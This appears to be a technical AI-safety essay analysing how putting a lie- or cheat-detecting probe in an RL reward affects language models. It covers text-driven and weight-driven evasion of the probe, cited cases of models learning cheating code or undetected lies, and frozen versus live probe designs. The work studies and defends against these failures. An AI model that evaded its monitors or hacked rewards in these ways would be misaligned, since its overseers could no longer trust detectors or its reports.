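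Ren and Sutherland (2024) use the same reasoning in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* to study how training on one example changes a network's predictions on another. In their example, training a small digit-recognition network to label a handwritten image as a 4 also makes it more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4, but has little effect on very different-looking images. Training a language model on one answer likewise makes similar answers slightly more probable.

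The relevant similarity is the overlap between gradients, called the empirical neural tangent kernel. Ren and Sutherland note that this kernel usually changes slowly during fine-tuning with a small learning rate. If the overlap between the rollouts and $x$ also persists, small effects on the score of $x$ can add up over many updates instead of cancelling out.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning. The change in a model's prediction on any text is a sum over the sampled rollouts, and each rollout contributes in proportion to its reward and its overlap with that text. The formula for $s(x)$ is the same result with a probe's score in place of the prediction.

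### What determines the sign

The reward penalizes high scores, but the formula does not guarantee that the score on $x$ will fall. Whether it falls depends on how the probe's direction relates to the directions that drive the output.

The relation is easiest to see for a probe on the last layer. The network multiplies the last activation by an output matrix, which has one row per token, and converts the results into probabilities. To make a sampled token more likely, gradient ascent moves the activation towards that token's row and away from the probability-weighted average of all rows. Let $o$ be this direction for "Paris". If the update also moves the activation on $x$ along $o$, the score changes in proportion to $A \, (w \cdot o)$, where $w$ holds the probe's coefficients.

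Take $w = (1, 0)$ and a "Paris" rollout with an advantage of $-0.4$:

| Output direction for "Paris" | $A \, (w \cdot o)$ | Score on the Paris sentence |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ | −0.24 | Falls |
| $(0,\ 1)$ | 0 | Stays the same |
| $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$ | +0.24 | Rises |

Making the penalized token less likely also weakens the activation that the probe reads if that activation helps to produce the token, and strengthens it if the activation makes the token less likely. The same rule applies to a probe in a middle layer, where $o$ is the direction at that layer that makes the token more likely.

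Prasad and colleagues consider a probe better evidence of belief if its direction influences the output. Such a probe has a large $w \cdot o$ for some words, so rewards on those words also change its score on fixed text. If a probe's direction correlates with falsehood but has no influence on the output, these rewards would affect its score less, though it would also be weaker evidence of what the network believes.

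Some of the learning cannot affect the score on fixed text at all. Tomihari separates the kernel into a part due to changes in the output matrix and a part due to changes in the weights that produce the activations. The output matrix comes after the activations, so changing it alters what the policy writes without altering the activations on a given text. (The exception is a model that reuses this matrix to turn input tokens into vectors.)

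The output-matrix part of the kernel is considerable. It depends on how similar the last-layer activations are across texts, and Tomihari measured an average cosine similarity of 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. An update to the output matrix on one text therefore tends to affect the word probabilities on many others. The output matrix also finished changing earlier in training than the other parameters. But Tomihari scaled each group's change to its own final value, so the result shows when the matrix changed, not how much of the new behaviour it explains.

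The other part of the kernel is harder to estimate. Mishra and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron-4B with GRPO on grade-school mathematics problems and found that the gradients from a group of rollouts lay mostly along about two directions, whether the group had two, four or eight rollouts. The gradient of a probe's score on a sentence about Paris is related to the gradients of rollouts about Paris, because the same weights process nearly the same tokens. Its overlap with the main directions of those rollout gradients may therefore be larger than the near-zero overlap expected of an unrelated gradient in a network with billions of weights, but how large has to be measured.

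### Splitting a change in score

The two effects usually occur together, so a fall in the average score does not reveal which one caused it. An exact split needs one additional measurement. Let $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}$ be averages over texts from the policy before and after training, and let $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ be the scores when the old and the new network read a text. Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s_{\text{old}}]$ gives

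$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s_{\text{new}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s_{\text{old}}] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s_{\text{old}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s_{\text{old}}]\big)}_{\text{text-driven}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}]}_{\text{weight-driven}}$$

The text-driven part compares the old network's average scores on the old and new texts. The weight-driven part compares the old and new networks' average scores on the new texts. The additional measurement, the old network's average score on the new texts, requires only a saved copy of the old weights.

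Evolutionary biologists know this identity as the Price equation. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives it the same way. A population's average trait can change because some types leave more descendants, or because descendants differ from their ancestors. In the language-model version, the types are texts, their frequencies are the texts' probabilities, and the trait is the probe's score. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) applies the equation to learning algorithms, including stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and describes it as the counterpart of the chain rule for changes of any size. The split therefore holds for a whole training run as well as for one small step.

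Critics of the Price equation call it a tautology. Frank (2012) accepts that it is a mathematical identity and that, in its most abstract form, it does not contain enough information to predict several rounds of selection. Likewise, applying the split to probe readings locates a past change but does not explain it or predict the next one.

A developer could instead measure the weight-driven part on the old texts and the text-driven part with the new network. This would give somewhat different numbers whenever both the texts and the scores change. The split above has the advantage of measuring the network on the texts that the trained policy writes.

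The split describes what changed after the weights moved, whereas the direct and indirect terms of the gradient are two reasons for moving them. An update that contains only the indirect term can produce both kinds of change.

### A policy with one shared weight

A policy that writes a single token shows this. The token is 1 with probability $p = \sigma(uv)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The activation and the probe's score are both $u$ after token 1 and both 0 after token 0. The reward is minus the score. The weight $u$ affects both the text and the activation, while $v$ determines how $u$ affects the text. For now, training changes only $u$, with a step size of 1.

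Let $u = v = 1$. Then $p = 0.731$, and the expected score is $p \times u = 0.731$. Token 1 earns a reward of $-1$, and the slope of its log-probability with respect to $u$ is $(1-p)v = 0.269$. Token 0 earns nothing. The indirect term is therefore

$$0.731 \times (-1) \times 0.269 = -0.197$$

and $u$ falls to 0.803. The probability of token 1 falls to 0.691, and the expected score falls to $0.691 \times 0.803 = 0.555$.

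The old network would have given token 1 a score of 1. On the new texts its average would be 0.691, so the text-driven change is $0.691 - 0.731 = -0.040$. The remaining change, from 0.691 to 0.555, is weight-driven and amounts to $-0.136$. More than three quarters of the improvement comes from the network's lower score on the same token, although no gradient passed through the probe. (Splitting the change in the other order gives $-0.032$ and $-0.144$.)

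The direct term would have been $-0.731$, because raising $u$ by a small amount raises the score equally whenever the policy writes token 1. The stop-gradient removes this term, which is the larger part of the gradient with respect to $u$, but the rest has the same sign.

Now let $v = -1$, so that a higher $u$ makes token 1 less likely. The initial probability of token 1 and the expected score are both 0.269. The indirect term is now $+0.197$, because raising $u$ makes the policy write the penalized token less often. The update raises $u$ to 1.197 and lowers the probability of token 1 to 0.232. The expected score still rises to 0.278, because the weight-driven change of $+0.046$ outweighs the text-driven change of $-0.037$.

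The update has lowered the reward it was meant to increase. The algorithm omits the direct term, $-0.269$, which would have outweighed the indirect term and lowered $u$. In general, a small policy-gradient step lowers expected reward whenever the omitted direct term opposes the indirect term strongly enough to reverse the slope along the step.

Training both weights, as an ordinary algorithm would, changes the balance:

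| Starting $v$ | Weights trained | Expected score, before and after | Text-driven | Weight-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $u$ only | 0.731 → 0.555 | −0.040 | −0.136 |
| 1 | $u$ and $v$ | 0.731 → 0.527 | −0.075 | −0.129 |
| −1 | $u$ only | 0.269 → 0.278 | −0.037 | +0.046 |
| −1 | $u$ and $v$ | 0.269 → 0.231 | −0.076 | +0.038 |

The weight $v$ affects only the text, so training it increases the text-driven part. When $v$ starts at $-1$, the increase is large enough to make the expected score fall, even though the score on token 1 still rises. Real networks have many weights that, like $v$, act after the probed layer, which is a reason to expect a larger text-driven share than in the first row.

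The example also agrees with the rotation argument. At $u = v = 1$, lowering $u$ and raising $v$ by the same small amount lowers the score but leaves their product, and so the text, almost unchanged. The indirect term is $-0.197$ for both weights, so the update has no component in that direction. The weight-driven drop occurs only because lowering $u$ also makes the penalized token less likely.

### Repeating the update

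Suppose again that $v$ stays at 1 and training changes only $u$. After ten updates, $u$ is about 0.07. The policy still writes token 1 in 52% of its rollouts, but the score on that token has fallen by 93%. If training continues, $u$ approaches zero and the probability of each token approaches 50%. The policy never stops writing the penalized token, because the reward difference between the tokens shrinks to zero along with the score.

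Adding a weight $b$ that affects only the text gives a better outcome. Let $p = \sigma(u + b)$, with $b$ starting at 0. The indirect term is the same for $u$ and $b$, so both fall by equal amounts. When $u$ has fallen from 1 to 0, $b$ has fallen to $-1$, and the probability of token 1 has dropped from 0.731 to 0.269. Most of the penalized behaviour has disappeared, but the policy still produces token 1 about 27% of the time, and this no longer raises the score.

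With $v$ fixed at $-1$, the outcome is the reverse. After three updates, the reward has reduced the share of rollouts in which the policy writes token 1 to only 16%, but has raised the probe's score on that token to 1.63. The expected score is 0.267, slightly below its starting value, because the behaviour is now rarer.

These outcomes complicate the argument in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that a probe penalty does not teach the policy to produce the same rollouts with different activations. The argument is correct about the form of the gradient but too strong as a prediction about the trained network, because the activations on a fixed rollout can change as a side effect, and repeated updates can make that change large. The toy network exaggerates the effect because the same weight affects both the token's probability and the probed activation. A large network can often make a token less likely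 through weights that hardly affect the probed activation.

A weight-driven drop is not always evasion either. In the example with $v = 1$, the activation $u$ promotes token 1, and a lower score correctly reflects that this influence has weakened. The score is misleading only if the probe is meant to detect the token itself. To tell whether a lie-detecting probe has been evaded, we would need to know whether the network still represents the claim as false in some other way, which the score alone cannot show.

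### A probe that reads only the prompt

Suppose a developer wants to discourage an agent from representing its situation as a test, and applies a probe to the last token of the prompt, before the policy writes anything. This removes the pressure from the score, because all rollouts for that prompt start from the same activations and so receive the same probe score.

If four rollouts with task rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 all get a probe score of 0.8, and the reward subtracts that score, their rewards become 0.2, 0.2, −0.8 and −0.8. The average also falls by 0.8, so the advantages remain +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the policy learns what it would have learned without the probe. If the probe's score is the whole reward, all advantages are zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of GRPO's objective then has zero gradient at every setting of the weights, under the usual convention that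 a group with identical rewards gets zero advantages. Only a separate KL penalty, if the developer uses one, still changes the policy.

Algorithms without a per-prompt baseline reach the same result only on average. Suppose a policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and both answers earn $-0.8$. Sampling "yes" makes "yes" less likely, and sampling "no" makes it more likely. The two effects cancel in expectation because the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ is zero for each prompt. Individual batches still add noise to the weights, but the noise is not biased toward a lower score.

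Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a more general result. For a single prompt, the expected gradient obeys

$$\|\text{gradient}\| \le 6 \, L \, \gamma \, \sigma_r^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the output, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward across answers. When all answers earn the same reward, $\sigma_r$ is zero and so is the gradient, however poor that reward is. The proof assumes a reward that depends only on the prompt and the answer, so for a live probe it limits the indirect term. It does not limit the direct term. A probe in the loss would push on the prompt's activations at full strength.

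Small changes to the training setup can remove this narrow exception. Suppose the probe also reads the first few words of the answer, so that four rollouts score 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.799. The bound by Razin and colleagues suggests a weak gradient, but GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation of the scores. If the probe's score is the whole reward, the highest and lowest rollouts receive advantages of about +1.4 and −1.4, the same as if the differences were a thousand times larger.

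An agent that acts over several turns can also change its later prompts, because the files it opens and the commands it runs determine the next text it receives. A probe's score on that text is no longer the same for every rollout, so the reward favours actions that lead to low-scoring inputs.

Multiplying the task reward by one minus the probe's score, by contrast, shrinks the advantages. With a prompt score of 0.8, task rewards of 1 and 0 become 0.2 and 0, and the advantages fall from ±0.5 to ±0.1. The policy therefore learns less from prompts that trigger the probe, unless the algorithm divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the shrinkage. In both cases the rollouts keep the same order, so the reward still doesn't push the policy towards a lower score on the prompt.

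The prompt's activations can change even when the probe's score cancels exactly, because the task reward still changes the shared weights and the fixed-text formula applies to prompts too. The probe's score may therefore rise or fall, but the same would happen if the developer had left the probe out of the reward.

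## When the indirect pressure is strong enough to matter

*No, detached linear probes won't save us* predicts that training with a probe in the reward can eventually lead to the same result as passing gradients through the probe. The commenters replied that the reward doesn't favour different activations for the same text, but their argument is about single updates. Neither claim holds in general, and the toy policies with one or two weights show why.

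In the toy policy with separate weights for the answer and for the probe's estimate $p$, "Warsaw" earns 0.9 and "Paris" earns $1-p$, which starts at 0.2. The average reward can approach its maximum of 1 only if the policy always answers "Paris" and $p$ is near zero. Gradient ascent through the probe reaches this outcome. "Paris" first falls to about 1% of rollouts, but $p$ falls too, and once it is below 0.1, "Paris" earns more than "Warsaw" and the policy switches to it. A policy gradient leaves $p$ at 0.8, so the policy settles on "Warsaw" and stays there however long training lasts.

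The commenters' claim is wrong as a forecast for the policy with a single shared weight, where ten updates with no gradient through the probe cut the score on the penalized token by 93%. It can also be wrong for real models. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes training a model with 4 billion weights using a probe penalty in the reward. The probe's scores fell even on identical text, but only after the policy had learned to write cheating code that the probe missed from the start.

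The two sides also mean different things by "obfuscation". The post uses the word for any lie that the probe misses, while the commenters use it only for weight-driven evasion. The post's broader sense is the relevant one for a developer who wants fewer undetected lies, and the choice of text alone can cause lies that the probe misses. How many it causes depends on quantities that the two sides mostly left out of their argument on the forum.

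### How far a reward can shift the odds

Let $\beta$ be the weight of the KL penalty and $\pi_0$ the original model. The policy with the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. When comparing two kinds of rollout, $Z$ cancels. Training multiplies their odds by $\exp(\Delta R/\beta)$, where $\Delta R$ is the difference in reward.

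The post imagines an excellent probe, with which only one rollout in 10,000 is a lie that gets past it. The formula gives these odds at the end of training:

| Extra reward for a missed lie | $\beta$ | Odds multiply by | Missed lies to honest rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 485 million | 49,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 148 | 0.015 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 22,000 | 2.2 to 1 |
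| 0 | any | 1 | 0.0001 to 1 |

Quadrupling $\beta$ turns a policy that almost always lies into one that lies undetected in 1.5% of its rollouts. If honest work earns as much reward as an undetected lie, the odds of lying do not change. The post is therefore right that a rarity of 1 in 10,000 offers little safety, but only when lying earns more reward and the KL penalty is weak. The penalty is often weak; Wong and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, at which even an extra reward of 0.01 would multiply the odds of lying by 22,000.

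The formula assumes that the reward stays a fixed function of the text, but with a live reader it changes as the weights change. Suppose 1% of rollouts are lies and the probe catches 99% of them, so that one rollout in 10,000 is a missed lie, as in the post. If the weights drift until the probe catches only 90%, one rollout in 1,000 is a missed lie, and the formula's odds of a missed lie at $\beta = 0.2$ rise from 0.015 to 0.15.

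Common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO also only approximate this objective (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026). The difference is large here for GRPO, which usually puts the K3 estimate of the penalty in the loss, where it acts as the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. This penalizes the policy when texts that the original model often wrote become unlikely, but almost not at all when a text that the original model rarely wrote becomes common.

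*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that once such training settles, no text that the policy still writes can have an expected group-relative score more than $\beta$ above the average. Suppose the missed lie gets a reward of 1, honest work gets 0 and $\beta$ is 0.2. In large groups, and if the algorithm only subtracts the group's average, the average reward must then reach at least 0.8. Missed lies would make up at least 80% of rollouts, compared with 1.5% under the exponential formula. The lie's initial rarity does not affect this result, only whether training ever finds the lie.

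### Whether training finds the behaviour

If one rollout in 10,000 contains a missed lie, the chance that 12,800 rollouts contain at least one is $1 - 0.9999^{12{,}800}$, or about 72%. With 256 rollouts per step, as in the runs by Wong and colleagues, 12,800 rollouts take only 50 steps. But a policy that has sampled a behaviour once is still far from learning it.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap with small language models that play a puzzle game. A key usually opens a chest, but in some games only a hammer does, and the original models rarely use the hammer. GRPO can teach them to use it only through a successful group, which is a set of attempts at one problem where at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. The expected number of successful groups, calculated before training, predicted which of 400 runs learned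 to switch to the hammer. The chance of learning to switch was 10% with about 10 expected groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80.

Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps with 16 groups of 16 rollouts. If a missed lie occurs once in 10,000 rollouts, about 10 of those 6,400 groups would contain one. Based on the puzzle's curve, the run would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of learning the lie, and it would need nearly 1,400 steps to have an even chance. These estimates are rough because the puzzle models had at most 85 million weights and no KL penalty, and the threshold changed with the learning rate, the optimizer and the model's size. The calculation also assumes that the lie succeeds when the honest attempts in its group fail.

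The puzzle results partly support both sides of the forum dispute. When the hammer was too rare, training made it rarer still, removing a quarter to a half of its remaining probability, because the key kept earning rewards. But with four to eight times the training, 15 of 20 runs learned the behaviour that no run had learned before. The behaviour also generalised. In one run, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. An evasive phrasing that training reinforces on one topic could spread to others in the same way.

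The post also argues against relying on rarity, because trained models find on the first attempt mathematical results that the models they were trained from would not find in 10,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning can indeed reach very rare behaviours, but it usually does so in stages. If a behaviour requires two independent habits, each present in one rollout in 100, it first appears in one rollout in 10,000. If the first habit alone raises the reward, training makes that habit common, and the full behaviour then appears in one rollout in 100. A penalty proportional to the probe's score creates more of these stages than one that applies only when the score crosses a threshold, because every small drop in the score raises the reward slightly.

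*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, describes a small experiment that trained a model with half a billion weights on arithmetic, using a grader with a planted bug: it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found the bug. The author then printed that wrong answer in the prompt, added an example that copied it, and made the sums longer. Within about five steps, the model went from never copying the answer to always copying it. Finally, the author required at least four lines with equals signs, so that cheating needed fake working. The model almost never produced this disguised cheat, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. These were single runs without a probe in the reward, but they suggest that slowness is weak protection once the policy samples a cheat regularly.

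### What honest work pays

Honest working was also an alternative to the disguised cheat, since it earned the same reward and the model already produced it. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, bases his position in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* on this point. He argues that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance, so the probe must be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well. If there is also a good way to do well, the probe only has to be harder to break than the good way is to learn.

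*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) turns a similar comparison into a formula. A model judges whether a program has a bug. The verdict "correct" always earns a reward of $b$, even on a buggy program, because nothing checks it. The verdict "buggy" earns $r$ only if the model also gives an input that makes the program fail, which it finds with probability $p$. The model should stay honest if $pr > b$. In seven settings, including code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with $pr > b$ ended with a dishonest model.

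Slightly below the line, the result depended on whether the model could improve in time. At $pr/b = 0.95$ on one logic task, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because training made the model's honest answers valid more often. Four control runs rewarded honest answers at random, with the same initial average, so improvement did not increase the reward. All four ended in bluffing. For a probe-based reward, the bluff corresponds to a lie that the probe misses. Whether training settles on such lies depends on the model's skill at the honest task, which changes during training.

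We can make the same comparison, with a detector, for the coding task of Wong and colleagues. A program earns 3 points for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling, but the model can cheat by overwriting the function that runs the tests. A flagged answer loses 3 points. If the detector catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, cheating earns $3.5 - 2.7 = 0.8$ on average. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns $0.5 + 1.05 - 0.3 = 1.25$. At the model's initial 20% success rate, an honest attempt also earns 0.8. In a test before training, the actual probe caught only 51% of cheats, with about 10% false alarms. At those rates, cheating earns about 2.0 and an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns about 1.3. The model learned to cheat in most runs with this probe.

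Easier problems help for the same reason. Without any detector, the share of runs that learned to cheat fell from 100% to 60% when the model could solve 49% of the training problems at the start instead of 20%, and cheating appeared about 70 steps later. Wong and colleagues extended these easier runs from 400 to 800 steps and found almost no further change. More training is therefore dangerous mainly when the model has not yet found a cheat that would earn it more reward.

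### Penalty size and the probe's errors

A larger penalty lowers the reward for lies that the probe catches, but not for those it misses. Suppose again that 1% of rollouts are lies and the probe catches 99 in every 100. Let a missed lie get the same reward as honest work and a caught lie get 1 less. By the exponential formula with $\beta = 0.2$, caught lies become 148 times rarer and missed lies stay as common as before. The total falls from 1% to about 0.017%, but the probe now catches only about 40% of the remaining lies. With a penalty of 2, it would catch fewer than one in 200. This drop can happen even if the network processes every sentence exactly as before, so the probe's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. In a biography-writing task, a hallucination probe used by Wong and colleagues caught 68% of the examples in its test set but only about 30% of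 the fabrications that emerged in training.

In their coding runs, small or infrequent penalties failed to stop the cheating at all. As the probe's share of the reward grew, fewer runs cheated (correlation −0.65), but the probe's scores on identical text also tended to fall further, though this correlation was much weaker (−0.24). When the penalty was proportional to the score and had twice the weight of the correctness reward, 40% of runs degenerated into useless answers that the probe didn't flag, such as a single irrelevant line of code.

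Dropping flagged rollouts from training avoids part of this problem, because a dropped rollout contributes no policy-gradient update that could weaken the probed activation as a side effect. With this method, Wong and colleagues found no fall in probe scores on identical text, although some policies still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed. *Drop the Act* (2026) also filters rollouts with a probe, to reduce reasoning that the model keeps writing for show after it has settled on an answer. On coding problems, the original probe still perfectly separated this reasoning from genuine reasoning after training.

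The pattern of a probe's errors matters as well as their number. If a probe misses 1% of lies at random, every lie has a low average reward and the policy has nothing to learn from the misses. If it always misses lies in one phrasing, that phrasing earns full reward every time. Wong and colleagues tested this by flipping correct labels at random to simulate detectors of 70% and 90% accuracy. The simulated detectors matched or beat real probes and language-model judges of equal or higher accuracy. Real probes tend to make errors a policy can exploit, such as those caused by the dependence on telltale words measured in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*.

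False alarms create pressure even when the policy never cheats. In one of the runs by Wong and colleagues, a sensitive probe flagged about 60% of rollouts at the start, all of them wrongly. The policy never learned to cheat, but the probe's scores drifted down until it flagged almost nothing. On a saved set of cheating answers, the share it caught fell from 89% to 48%. This happened because honest rollouts differed in how strongly they triggered the probe, so the reward still favoured those that triggered it less.

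### Retraining the probe, and defeating several at once

A developer who notices such damage could retrain the probe on the current activations, say every 100 steps, and continue. Nanda considers this more dangerous than keeping one probe fixed, although he expects it to make the penalty more effective. If a network changes how it represents falsehood so that a fixed probe no longer detects it, a new probe trained afterward may still find it. A network can evade a repeatedly retrained probe for long only by representing falsehood in a way that no probe of that type can read.

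A commenter objected that Nanda had not explained why the risk should grow with each round of retraining. The commenter argued that a network that responded to the first probe with another linearly readable representation would probably do so again. Nanda answered that repeated retraining puts much more optimization pressure on readability. His argument is strongest for a probe in the loss, where gradients push directly against each new set of coefficients. With a policy gradient, the pressure passes through the choice of text and shared weights, and may never become strong enough to matter. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that periodic retraining made little difference to how often policies ended up honest, but this does not show whether a probe could still read their representations after a much longer run.

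Another commenter guessed that reinforcement learning might defeat more probes than direct gradients would. Backpropagation through one probe finds a change that stops that probe from firing, but a second probe with different coefficients may keep working. Reinforcement learning has no access to the coefficients, so it has to find behaviour that scores well, and that behaviour may lack the evidence every detector relies on. Nanda replied that he would rather see experiments than guess.

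The experiments by Wong and colleagues seem to support the commenter's guess more strongly for text-driven evasion than for weight-driven evasion. They trained a policy against one language-model judge, whose accuracy then fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. These judges received only text, so writing that evades one detector can also evade others. Changes in how the network processed identical text were more local. With a penalty on a probe at layer 22 of 36, probe scores dropped at that layer and somewhat at layer 18, but not at layers 9, 27 or 35.

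### Keeping a detector out of training

The main objection to all such rewards is that they make the result hard to check. A critic of Nanda's post argued that a developer who trains on behaviour can still examine the model's written reasoning, and one who trains on neither can examine the activations. After training on the activations, nothing further upstream is left to examine. If the bad behaviour disappears, the developer cannot tell whether the model has improved or its internals have become misleading. The critic also expected companies to adopt any useful method until someone showed that it caused obfuscation, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

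Nanda answered that "held-out detector" covers many tools. Training may break a linear probe but leave a non-linear one working, or break probes for one concept but not for another. He also doubts that interpretability is a good enough final test yet to be worth reserving for that purpose, since he trusts no existing lie detector.

Both positions depend on whether detectors share blind spots. Suppose training leaves only lies that the first probe misses. A second probe that catches 99% of lies still catches 99% of these if its errors are unrelated to the first probe's. If it shares half of the first probe's blind spots, it catches only about half. A developer can estimate the overlap before training by checking how often the second detector catches what the first misses, although training may later increase the proportion of lies that both miss.

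There is some evidence that a probe kept out of the reward can still work after a bad training run. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, a linear probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still read the correct answer from the activations after the model had learned to bluff. The reward in that task did not depend on the probe. Developers need sound processes as well as good intentions to keep a probe out of the reward. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that companies can accidentally optimize properties they meant to hold out, and then draw badly wrong conclusions from their own evaluations.

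## What a separate frozen copy removes in theory

A developer who puts a live probe in the reward uses the same activations to train the policy and to check it. A separate frozen copy only partly resolves this conflict. The reward is computed from the copy's activations, so a monitor can still use the policy's own, but reward also affects those through channels that freezing the copy does not block.

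| Channel | Live reader | Refreshed reader | Frozen reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct term in a policy-gradient update | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Direct term in the full gradient of the average reward | Present | Absent between reloads | Absent |
| Movement of the reader itself | At every update | At every reload | None |
| Choice of text | Open | Open | Open |
| Change in the policy's activations through shared weights | Open | Open | Open |

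The first two rows differ because a policy-gradient algorithm leaves out the direct term no matter which model the probe is on. The missing gradient is therefore not an advantage of using a frozen copy. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath describes two separate defences. The first is that the training code doesn't backpropagate through the probe, and the second is that the probe is on a different model. Only the second requires a separate copy.

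### The first update is identical

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights at the start of training and $s_\theta(y)$ the probe's score when a network with weights $\theta$ reads text $y$. A live reader computes $s_\theta(y)$ and a frozen reader computes $s_{\theta_0}(y)$. Before the first update $\theta = \theta_0$, so the two scores agree on every possible text. The same batch of rollouts therefore gets the same rewards and the same advantages $A_i$, and the algorithm multiplies them by the same log-probability gradients:

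$$\Delta\theta_{\text{live}} = \eta \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i) = \Delta\theta_{\text{frozen}}$$

This holds for any probe and any baseline. The first update changes the policy's weights identically whether the reader is live or frozen, so the policy's activations also change identically on every fixed text, including the sentence that places Marie Curie's birth in Paris. If the update with a live reader slightly raises that sentence's truth score from a probe on the policy, the update with a frozen reader raises it by the same amount.

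In the two-token policy with one shared weight, $u$ falls from 1 to 0.803 with either reader, but the measured improvement differs. The expected score falls to 0.555 with the live reader and only to 0.691 with the frozen reader, because the frozen reader still gives token 1 a score of 1. The change in a frozen reader's average score is always exactly the text-driven part, so a developer who also runs the probe on the policy's own network can subtract this from the total change measured there to find the weight-driven part.

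The designs separate once the weights have moved. Let $\delta_k(y) = s_{\theta_k}(y) - s_{\theta_0}(y)$ be the drift in a text's score after $k$ updates, and let the reward be minus the score. For an algorithm that subtracts a baseline and does nothing else to the reward, the next average updates from the same weights differ by

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{live}} - \Delta\theta_{\text{frozen}} = -\eta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\delta_k(y) - \bar\delta_k\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

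where $\bar\delta_k$ is the average drift. If every score has dropped by 0.2, the difference is zero, and the live reader trains the policy just as the frozen one would. Only uneven drift matters. It also starts small, since the drift after one update is itself proportional to the step size $\eta$. In the two-token policy, which takes unrealistically large steps, the second update lowers $u$ by 0.172 with the live reader and by 0.214 with the frozen one.

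### What freezing buys

With a frozen reader, the score of each text is a constant $s_0(y)$, and the weights enter the average reward only through the probabilities:

$$J(\theta) = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \, s_0(y)$$

When a separate frozen copy reads the text, two policies that write every text with the same probability earn the same reward, even if their activations differ. Commenters on *No, detached linear probes won't save us* argued that, once the text is given, a probe in the reward does not favour particular activations. Their argument describes what one policy-gradient update computes when the reader is live, but it is true of the objective itself only when the reader is frozen. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, where a frozen reader scores practice problems that a policy writes, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that the policy cannot raise its reward by shifting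 the activations that the probe reads.

Four rollouts on the Curie prompt might earn rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If the policy's activations have drifted by halfway through training, a live probe might give the worst falsehood a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9. Its reward would then rise to 0.5 and the average to 0.6, shrinking its advantage from −0.4 to −0.1. The penalty would be only a quarter as strong, although the text hasn't changed. With a probe on the frozen copy, the advantage would stay at −0.4.

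The guarantee does not depend on the training algorithm. Evolution strategies and selection among finished runs bring the direct term back when the reader is live. With a frozen reader, a network whose activations rotate away from the probe gets no extra reward. Freezing also restores the assumption under which Williams proved that REINFORCE follows the gradient of expected reward. With $v = -1$ in the two-token policy, the first update moves the live reader's expected score the wrong way, from 0.269 to 0.278, but lowers the frozen reader's to 0.232.

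A refreshed reader gives this protection only between reloads. If the developer reloads it every 100 steps, drift has no effect on the reward until the next reload, when all the accumulated drift affects it at once. The policy gradient does not optimize for that later gain, but selection can favor it, as in the game by Krueger and colleagues. A developer who chooses among runs by the reward from each run's own refreshed reader selects for drift that raises this reward.

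### What freezing costs

A frozen reader is in effect a reward model, a network trained to grade text. One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* pointed out that a standard reward model is already close to a linear probe on a language model's last layer. The reader need not share a base model with the policy. Wolf and colleagues used a frozen copy of a Qwen model as the reader while training policies from the unrelated Mistral and Phi families, and the rewards still improved the problems these policies wrote. So a policy can learn to write text that a frozen reader overrates, as it can with other reward models.

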